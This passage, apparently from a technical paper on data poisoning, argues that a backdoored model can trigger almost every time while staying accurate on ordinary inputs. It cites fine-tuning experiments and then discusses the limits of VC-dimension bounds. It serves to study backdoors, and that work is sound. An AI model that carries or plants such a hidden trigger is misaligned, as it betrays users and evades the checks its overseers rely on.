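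A backdoor's success rate is not even a lower bound on the adversarial risk, because inputs with the attacker's trigger are practically absent from D and so hardly count towards that risk. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the models behaved normally on inputs without the trigger, so a model can have a backdoor that works almost every time and still be accurate on ordinary inputs.

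The worst-case theorems also cannot supply the missing values for a particular dataset. If a network can fit every possible labelling of 50,000 distinct training images, its VC dimension d is at least 50,000. Changing one image gives η = 1/50,000, so ηd is at least 1. The upper bound of 16ηd then exceeds 100%, and the lower bound guarantees only that some distribution forces a risk of at least 1%. The lower bound relies on rare points with unrelated labels, whereas photographs of airplanes resemble one another, so the label of one is evidence about the labels of others.
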